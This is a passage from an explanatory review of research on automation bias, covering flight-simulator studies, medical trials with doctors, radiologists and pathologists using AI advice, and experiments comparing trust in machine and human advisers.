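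The researchers scored each choice as +1 if the student sided with the computer and −1 if they sided with the gauges. Because the versions were balanced, a student who always picked the more reliable source and split ties evenly would average zero. The actual average was 0.01 overall, −0.01 in a scenario about a car with an oil warning, and 0.04 in one about an overheating reactor. Skitka concludes that people do not discount other sources in favour of a computer, and that they make commission errors because they fail to look at those sources.

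This is probably the best explanation of the results from the simulated flights, where the students had to attend to a joystick. But the scenarios made the right answer unusually easy to find, because they told students that the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. People in a cockpit aren't given such figures. The students also had nothing else to do during the scenarios, so the results show that people can weigh a computer's advice sensibly, but not that they usually do.

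Although the average was zero, people also differed from one another. In the aeroplane scenario, one cluster of students sided with the computer in about two-thirds of choices, and the other sided with the gauges about as often. No personality trait that the researchers tested predicted a preference for the computer in all three scenarios.

The car and reactor scenarios tested whether a preference for action could also cause commission errors. In the simulated flights, the monitor's wrong recommendations were always to do something, so students may have followed them because they preferred to act. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other indicated that all was well. Students sided with the computer in about 68% of choices when it indicated a shutdown, and with the gauges in about 69% when they did. Students seem to have favored whichever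 source indicated that action was needed.

Skitka treats this preference as a bias, but it may have been good sense. Suppose that the computer is right 80% of the time and shows an overheating reactor, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show a normal one. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources make errors independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is:

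(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

A shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. In some versions of the story, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. At a 31% risk of that, a supervisor could sensibly act on the less reliable source. The students preferred action much more strongly in the versions with a threat to health.

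### Professional pilots

Because students in a psychology laboratory have little training and nothing at stake, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them of five other signs that would accompany a real engine fire. During the flight, the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire.

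Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, which suggests that they believed the evidence was there.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

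Aviation Today suggests that these mistakes may reflect self-doubt as much as faith in the system. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may find it easier to believe that they missed something than that the computer is wrong. If so, an automated flight may lower the pilot's confidence in their own grasp of the situation without raising their opinion of the machine.

The engine-fire result has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many pilots would have shut the engine down without the warning system. An earlier simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), on which Skitka based the aeroplane scenario, compared a traditional paper checklist with one that sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. Among crews with the automatic checklist, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with the paper one. Experience evidently doesn't remove the effect of automation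 on decisions, although this study compared two aids and had no group without one.

### Machines that fail at a steady rate

The simulated flights don't show why people stop looking. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Their participants simultaneously tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that detected and fixed engine malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

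For some participants, the automation was equally reliable throughout, catching either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant automation caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the varying automation caught about 82%. When participants had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all of the malfunctions the automation missed, even when its reliability was constant.

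Complacency in this sense therefore depends on having other work to do. It also seems to depend on the machine performing steadily, because people who see its performance change have a reason to keep checking. As a result, a less reliable machine could have made a slightly safer team, though it would have kept the person busy. If the 33% held for the better of the two constant machines, then person and machine together caught about 92% of malfunctions. The varying machine caught only 72% on its own, but closer supervision raised the joint figure to about 95%.

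Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling people complacent just because they miss a machine's failures. Someone with several tasks can't watch all of them at once, and the best strategy is to look most often at whatever changes most or matters most. A person who follows that strategy perfectly will still miss some failures of a reliable machine. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to record where people looked and show that they looked less often than they should have. The same objection applies to the simulated flights, where students who ignored the gauges and followed the monitor would have scored higher than the unaided students.

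*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brings this work together with the research on automation bias and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. People who see a machine work without incident check it less. This saves effort and does no apparent harm, so they check it even less, until something goes wrong. Both problems appear in experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not cure complacency. The review also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The training in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors but didn't eliminate them, so the conclusion holds there only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

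In some of the experiments the review covers, participants made commission errors by accepting a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to detect the mistake. They may have looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, much as the pilots remembered signs of fire that weren't there. A log showing that someone opened the right page is therefore weak evidence that they checked the machine's answer.

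### Advice before and after a decision

Whether people rely on a machine too much or too little may depend on when they see its answer. Students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments relied too much on the camouflage detector when they saw its answer before deciding and too little when they saw it only afterwards, although the tasks also differed. People who see the machine's answer after deciding have already done the work and have their own answer to defend.

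*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* isolates the effect of timing better because everyone judged the same cases. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain decided whether several defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that gave wrong assessments. Some people saw the assessment before making their own judgement, and others saw it after. The wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them first.

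This supports asking people for their own answer before showing them a machine's. But an experiment designed to test wrong advice can show only the benefits of asking first. When the machine is right, people who have already given an answer may ignore it, as most of Dzindolet's students did. Whether asking first helps overall depends on how often the machine is right when the person is wrong, and how often the person then switches to its answer.

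### What a comparison with no aid leaves out

The basic finding also holds outside flight simulators. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice led medical students to miss fewer prescribing errors than they did without any advice, and incorrect advice led them to miss more. Many recent experiments are narrower because every participant has the aid. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues discuss, all participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Such a design can show under what conditions people correct a machine more or less often, but not how many errors they would have made without it.

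Even the experiments with an unaided group lack a human adviser. Skitka's report concludes that automation bias is "something unique to automated decision making contexts", which goes further than the results allow. The unaided students show that people miss fewer events without an aid, but not what would happen if a person announced the events. The gauges don't provide that comparison because they are also machines. Nor does the experiment with pairs, because the second student worked alongside the monitor rather than replacing it.

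People sometimes follow other people against the evidence of their own eyes. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers on those trials agreed with the group. But Asch's participants faced social pressure that a monitor doesn't exert, so his figure can't show how often Skitka's students would have followed a person's wrong calls. Testing that would require another group of students, who heard the same 88 correct calls, six silences and six wrong calls from a co-pilot. If they too followed about four of the six wrong calls, the average of 3.92 in Skitka's experiment would reflect how busy people treat advice from any source that is usually right.

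## Trials with doctors using AI advice

Specialist doctors sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice from an AI, so neither expertise nor modern AI has eliminated automation bias. Yet in most trials that compare doctors' performance with and without AI, they do at least as well with it, though automation bias can still occur within the same set of decisions.

### Right answers that turn wrong

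In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed a measure of automation bias that is now standard in medicine. Researchers record a doctor's judgement before the advice appears, then count a commission error each time the doctor changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology, who made 736 decisions in total. The doctors first answered each question alone. An assistant built on the language model Llama 4 Scout then showed them its answer, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and they could change their own. The table sorts the decisions by who was right at the start. The paper gives some of the counts, and the rest follow by subtraction.

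| Doctor's first answer | Assistant's answer | Decisions | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | – | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | – | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | – |
| All | | 736 | 110 | 23 |

On their own, the doctors got 521 answers right, or 70.8%. After seeing the assistant's advice, they changed 23 right answers to wrong ones and 110 wrong answers to right ones, which raised the total to 608, or 82.6%. Like the monitor in Skitka's simulated flights, the assistant caused new errors but raised total accuracy. Only 17 of the 23 new errors count as automation bias, because in the other six cases the assistant had given the same right answer as the doctor, and the doctor changed it anyway.

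Those 17 errors are 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the doctor was right and the assistant wrong. A hospital can use the 2.3% figure to estimate how many errors to expect. The 35% figure is a better measure of how doctors behave when a machine wrongly contradicts them, because only the 2.3% figure would fall if the assistant improved and the doctors treated it just as before.

The doctors lost more by ignoring good advice. They stuck with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which the assistant had the right one. The assistant was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors did not defer indiscriminately, because automation bias would have made them give up nearly every right answer the assistant contradicted. This is a very demanding definition of automation bias.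 The doctors gave up a third of those answers, which is still a substantial bias by the usual measure.

Committing to an answer first may also have made these doctors harder to sway, as it did with the people in Spain who judged defendants. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found the same effect in physicians. The standard measure requires a first judgement, so it may understate the bias in clinics where doctors see the machine's answer from the start.

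### Pathologists and a countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI system. About half of the system's estimates were highly accurate, and the others contained substantial errors.

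The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, going from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The changes from right to wrong made up about 7% of these estimates, within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found elsewhere in medicine.

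By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the typical error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

These results can both be true. Suppose that 27% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 40%, later sees the AI's estimate of 8%, and settles on 24%. The error has shrunk from 13 percentage points to 3, but the estimate is now below the cutoff for deciding whether to run the test, while the true figure is above it, so a decision based on the estimate will be wrong.

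Some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without the AI. The experts made their second estimates from scratch two weeks later, and judgements of this kind vary a lot, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed that threshold by chance. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, since everyone worked without the AI first. A group that judged the images twice without help would have shown how many changes and how much improvement to expect without the AI.

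The study also measured anchoring, the pull that a number someone has seen exerts on their own estimate. A common way to express it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The pathologist who went from 40% to 24% after advice of 8% moved 16 points out of a possible 32, so the advice had a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all 560 estimates, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.44 and the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55.

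Giving a machine nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually beats either one. The experts were also somewhat selective, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap would arise even if the experts ignored the AI, since a second look tends to correct a poor first estimate.

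Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, and suggest that people may accept advice from algorithms more readily than from other people. But their experiment had no human adviser, so the comparison is between pathologists reading tissue and other people doing other tasks.

For half of the images, the experts had ten seconds each, with a countdown on the screen. They went from right to wrong 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each average comes from only 19 errors that varied widely in size, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

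There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more when they were hurried. The researchers calculated a variant of the weight of advice for nearly all the estimates, and it rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Earlier experiments outside medicine had mixed results on whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on machines. A timer on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of specimens still waiting.

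### Wrong advice planted by researchers

Nobody knows in advance when a real system will make a mistake, so researchers often plant the mistakes themselves. In a well-known experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

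| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong with wrong advice. But the table doesn't include ratings of the same mammograms without a suggestion, and some of those images may have been hard to rate.

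Other experiments compare people's performance with and without AI. Sánchez describes one in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These were omission errors by specialists whose job is to search such images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

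No patient's care depended on these simulated readings, so the participants may have been less careful than usual. But clinicians also follow wrong machine advice in practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study in which automated readings of heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

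Researchers have since planted errors in the advice of language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left them unaltered for the rest. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

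Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%.

The trial's abstract attributes this to automation bias, but the design can't separate automation bias from the loss of good advice. On three of the cases, only one group received useful recommendations, so a doctor in the other group who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve those cases without help. If the whole 14-point gap came from these three cases, the gap on them averaged about 28 points.

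That is close to the benefit of good advice in a slightly earlier trial in Pakistan. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The cases and doctors may have differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, losing good advice could explain much of the gap in the later trial, even if few doctors had followed the bad advice.

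Nor can the trial show that the training was useless, as Sánchez points out, because every participant had taken the course.

A follow-up trial gave both groups the same flawed advice, which removes the first problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The lights reflected the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

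So at least some of the errors in the other group were avoidable. But the lights are also an automated aid, and a green light on a bad recommendation could make doctors less suspicious than no light would. Three models are also more likely to catch an error that a researcher has inserted into another model's answer than an error that all of them tend to make.

### The Swedish screening trial

AI can improve cancer screening even if specialists often follow bad advice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result.

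The trial compared two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported approach cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

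Each percentage is the share of cancers that screening found, out of a total that also includes "interval" cancers, which came to light before the next screening. For every 10,000 women, Sánchez reports that screening found about 64 cancers with AI and 50 without, and that roughly another 16 and 18 appeared later. Screening therefore found 64 out of 80 cancers with AI, or about 80%, and 50 out of 68 without it, or about 74%.

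Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and the small drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so some of the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have gone undetected for longer. Finding them early may save lives, but a few might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

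The Swedish trial's result is compatible with the experiments on automation bias partly because the trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice, while Dratsch's experiment measured the effect of wrong advice. The trial didn't count how many cancers a radiologist dismissed because the AI had given them a low score. There may have been some, because *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version of a screening system gave its top score to only 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under the Swedish arrangement, a single radiologist would have had to catch the other 13% despite their lower scores.

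The frequency of errors matters even more. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the doctors gained about 16 right answers per 100 decisions when the assistant was right, and lost about 18 per 100 when it was wrong. If an assistant is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases and doctors treat it the same way, the net gain per 100 decisions is:

16.1 × (1 − *e*) − 18.5 × *e*

At the actual error rate of 12.5%, that comes to 11.8 points. It falls to zero when the assistant is wrong about 47% of the time. In Dratsch's main test, the planted errors affected 30% of the mammograms, which Sánchez says is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. In the Pakistani trials that used planted errors, they affected half of the cases. An experimenter can therefore make the same doctors look better or worse off with AI by choosing how often it is wrong.

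A trial with a few dozen doctors must include many errors in the AI advice for researchers to study their effects. But the calculation assumes that doctors behave the same way whatever the error rate. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives reason to expect that doctors may check the advice less when a system almost never fails.

### Experience, checking and blame

Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the reliance score. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Relying less on the AI should protect pathologists from bad advice, but it could also lead them to reject good advice. The results of Dratsch's experiment were more encouraging, because experienced radiologists resisted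 wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones and did no worse when the suggestions were right.

Using AI might weaken that expertise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths called adenomas in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could also explain the drop, so this evidence of harm is only preliminary. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so the same kind of system may help doctors while they use it but make them worse at finding adenomas without it.

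*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference could be why AI has clearly helped in screening but had little effect in a trial by Goh and colleagues. The 50 doctors in that trial scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

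The difficulty of checking is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the full one, because the doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points on the same kind of task. They had been trained to use the model, and their unaided colleagues scored much lower than those in Goh's trial, so there was more room to improve. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 which find that language models improve doctors' diagnoses on average, though results vary widely between models, cases and study designs.

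Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether each source the AI assistant cited supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When a doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Doctors also accepted correct advice more often when at least one source seemed to support it (77% of cases) than when none did (34%).

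The doctors were not randomly assigned to see convincing citations, and a doctor who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the doctors who gave up right answers had often checked the sources first and come away with the wrong impression, so warning them to check would not have been enough. Explanations can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which a model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

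Making doctors accountable might encourage them to check AI advice, but the medical trials here didn't vary accountability, and varying it made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's experiment. The law could also push doctors towards either accepting or rejecting the advice. Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. A doctor who mainly fears being sued for disregarding information has a reason to accept the AI's advice. Sánchez relays a suggestion that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that "the AI said so" should not count as a reason.

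### The same wrong advice from a person

Most of these trials, like the flight experiments, don't include a human adviser who gives the same wrong advice, so they can't show whether doctors defer to machines more than to colleagues. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and said that it came either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. This counts against the idea that doctors follow bad advice because a machine gave it, at least when the alternative is an expert. But the researchers changed only the stated source of the advice, and a real colleague can explain their reasoning when asked, notice that the doctor looks doubtful, and change their mind.

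## Experiments on initial trust in human and machine advisers

People usually expect more of a machine than of another untrained person, but there is little evidence that they expect more of it than of a human expert. The standard account extends the first finding to human experts without good evidence.

In a typical experiment, everyone receives the same advice, but the researchers tell some participants that it comes from a machine and others that it comes from a person. Nobody learns whether the advice is right, so participants judge it by what they already believe about machines and people. Suppose a hospital shows its new pharmacists a dose of 300 milligrams on their first morning, and tells half of them that it comes from the dosing software and half that it comes from a colleague. If many more of them accept the software's dose without recalculating it, the label is the likely reason,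 because the dose is the same.

But people infer more from a label than whether the adviser is a machine. The pharmacists might picture the software as the product of years of testing and the colleague as a trainee, or the software as a cheap program and the colleague as the head of the department. A researcher who wants to compare machines with people in general still has to pick a particular machine and a particular person, and the result can depend on that choice.

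### Predicting an aid's mistakes

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, told students that an aid was imperfect and asked them to predict how well it would do at a visual detection task. Over 200 trials, the students predicted an average of 14.19 errors from a machine and 46.17 from a person, or expected success rates of 93% and 77%.

The human adviser was a previous participant, and so a fellow student. The students had good reason to expect many mistakes from someone who, like them, had no training in the task. They may have thought only that a purpose-built detector would do better than a beginner, which is weak evidence of how they would compare it with a trained military observer.

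The students also did not expect the machine to be nearly perfect. They predicted 14 errors in 200 trials, or about one in every 14, and no hospital would keep using dosing software that was wrong that often. The warning may have lowered their expectations, but people who assume that machines hardly ever fail should still have predicted fewer errors.

Across three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet and colleagues found that the students preferred to rely on themselves. In questionnaires the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to underuse the automated ones. The researchers explain this by the perfect automation schema. If they are right, the students' choices reflect their trust after seeing errors, and only their predictions measure initial trust.

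### The same advice from an algorithm and from people

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, showed 84 people advice that supposedly came from either a human adviser or an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. People judged the same arguments to be more objective and rational when they thought an expert system had produced them. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice came from an expert system and took the form of if-then rules.

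People who saw the machine as objective didn't necessarily expect it to make fewer errors, since an objective adviser can still be wrong. The name "expert system" may also have improved their opinion of the machine, because it implies expertise.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people act on such beliefs. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the advice from past participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

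The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance between their first guess and the advice that people moved. It averaged 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 pounds on advice attributed to an algorithm, but only to 149 pounds on the same advice attributed to other people. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists did not compare advice from algorithms with advice from people.

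The algorithm had a similar advantage in several other experiments by Logg's team:

| Task | Source of the human advice | Weight given to the algorithm | Weight given to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 48 participants | 0.38 | 0.26 |
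| Guessing a man's weight (students) | One participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate | One participant out of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the first experiment, people differed widely in how much weight they gave the algorithm. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some people must have largely ignored the algorithm while others adopted its answer almost completely. People who were better with numbers gave it slightly more weight. Older participants relied on it about as much as younger ones.

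The song experiment is the hardest to explain without some preference for algorithms. Participants gave advice labelled as an aggregation of 275 people's predictions little more than half the weight they gave advice labelled as an algorithm's. People told only that a figure came from "an algorithm" may assume it used more information than a person has, but an aggregation of 275 predictions should sound impressive too. Participants may not have realised how accurate an average of many guesses can be, in which case they were underrating crowds as much as they were favouring machines.

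For the estimate in the table's last row, Logg's team told 671 people where each piece of advice came from. The human advice came from one randomly chosen participant, while the algorithm's was based on the estimates of 314. To be accurate, a person should give one equally good stranger a weight of 0.5 and an average of 314 strangers a weight of nearly 1. Participants gave the single stranger 0.24, which is 0.26 too little, and the algorithm 0.34, which is 0.66 too little. They relied more on the algorithm than on the stranger, but they also underused it more, because its advice warranted much more weight.

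Specialists had not expected these results. Before publishing, Logg and colleagues described the experiment on romantic attraction to 119 researchers, most of whom they reached through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Participants actually gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by slightly less than 0.14.

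### Choosing between a machine and oneself

Some of the evidence that people distrust algorithms comes from experiments in which they choose between an algorithm's answer and their own. People who choose their own answer may distrust the algorithm or just overrate themselves. To separate these explanations, Logg's team asked 403 people to choose whose estimate of a US state's rank in airline passengers would determine their bonus. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

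The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. This fits the theory that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing it with their own ability. A study that only let people choose between a machine and themselves would therefore understate how much they prefer a machine to another person.

Even 66% is far more than the 19% of students who bet on the camouflage detector after learning that it was much better than they were. Those students had already done the task, whereas Logg's participants chose before seeing the information they needed for an estimate. Logg's participants had also read that the algorithm was a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", but had read no comparable praise of the other participant.

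Logg's team put the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources and relied on it less than the public did, much as experienced pathologists relied less on AI than their juniors did.

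According to Logg and colleagues, this made the professionals less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. That conclusion is based on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor. The advice was a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The professionals also differed from the public in being older on average and mostly men (67 of 70).

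### Matters of taste and morals

Participants still relied more on the algorithm's advice than on other people's when they predicted how attractive a woman called Julia would find a man in a photograph. This is surprising, since one might expect people to prefer machines for calculations and people for romantic matters. However, a prediction of what Julia thinks has a right answer, and participants had no personal stake in it.

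People seem less willing to rely on algorithms in matters of their own taste. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people relied on their friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. A friend may know things about someone's taste that the software doesn't, so this preference need not reflect distrust of machines. To test for distrust, an experiment would have to compare the software with a stranger who had the same information. Logg and colleagues also suggest that people accept machines more readily where they have long used them. For example, most people are used to weather forecasts from computer models but not to clothing advice from computers.

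Prejudice against machine advice may be strongest in ethics. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), which reproduces an article from the Wharton business school, describes a study of advice on moral questions. Participants said at first that they preferred advice from a human, but they struggled to tell it from AI advice. Their aversion to the AI weakened as they saw more of its guidance.

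So the initial preference seems to have depended more on who gave the advice than on the advice itself. But people's inability to tell two pieces of advice apart doesn't prove that both are good. The growth in trust with exposure is also a change in learned trust, from wariness of the machine to acceptance, which is the opposite of what the standard account predicts.

This result should make us cautious about applying the older experiments to language models. When Logg's team asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common kind of answer, given by 42%, was about mathematics, equations or calculation. People who think of a calculation when they read "algorithm" may think of something quite different when they read "chatbot", and may trust it with different tasks.

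People don't always rate machine advisers above human ones, even for forecasts. In Prahl and Van Swol's *Out with the humans, in with the machines* (2021), participants made a series of forecasts about either humanitarian planning or management, tasks chosen because they differ in how easily someone can show that an answer is right. Some participants had a human adviser, some had a machine, and others had one replaced by the other halfway through. Participants rated the human advisers as more expert, more useful and more similar to themselves. Because they received advice over a series of forecasts, these ratings may reflect experience as well as first impressions.

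### New teammates and robots

People have to work alongside a teammate, whereas an adviser may give one answer and never appear again. At first, people often trust a machine teammate less than a human one.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine working in a team organising an author's book tour. The team's data analyst had left, and a replacement called Dawn was about to arrive. Everyone read essentially the same portfolio, which listed Dawn's strengths, good feedback from colleagues and an award for best data analyst. Half the participants read that Dawn was an AI.

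On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI lower than the human for overall trustworthiness (3.75 against 4.02) and for "affective" trust, which concerns care and good intentions (3.58 against 4.02). Scores barely differed for "cognitive" trust, which concerns competence and reliability (4.24 against 4.28). When participants had the same evidence of skill for both, they seem to have thought them equally capable and rated the human higher only for warmth.

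Georganta and Ulfert also found no difference in "trust behaviours", but their measure of these was weak. Participants chose how the team should divide its work and respond to a change of plan, without ever working with Dawn. Someone who wanted the whole team to decide together scored higher than someone who wanted the supervisor to decide. The scores may say more about how people like teams to make decisions than about whether they would rely on Dawn's figures.

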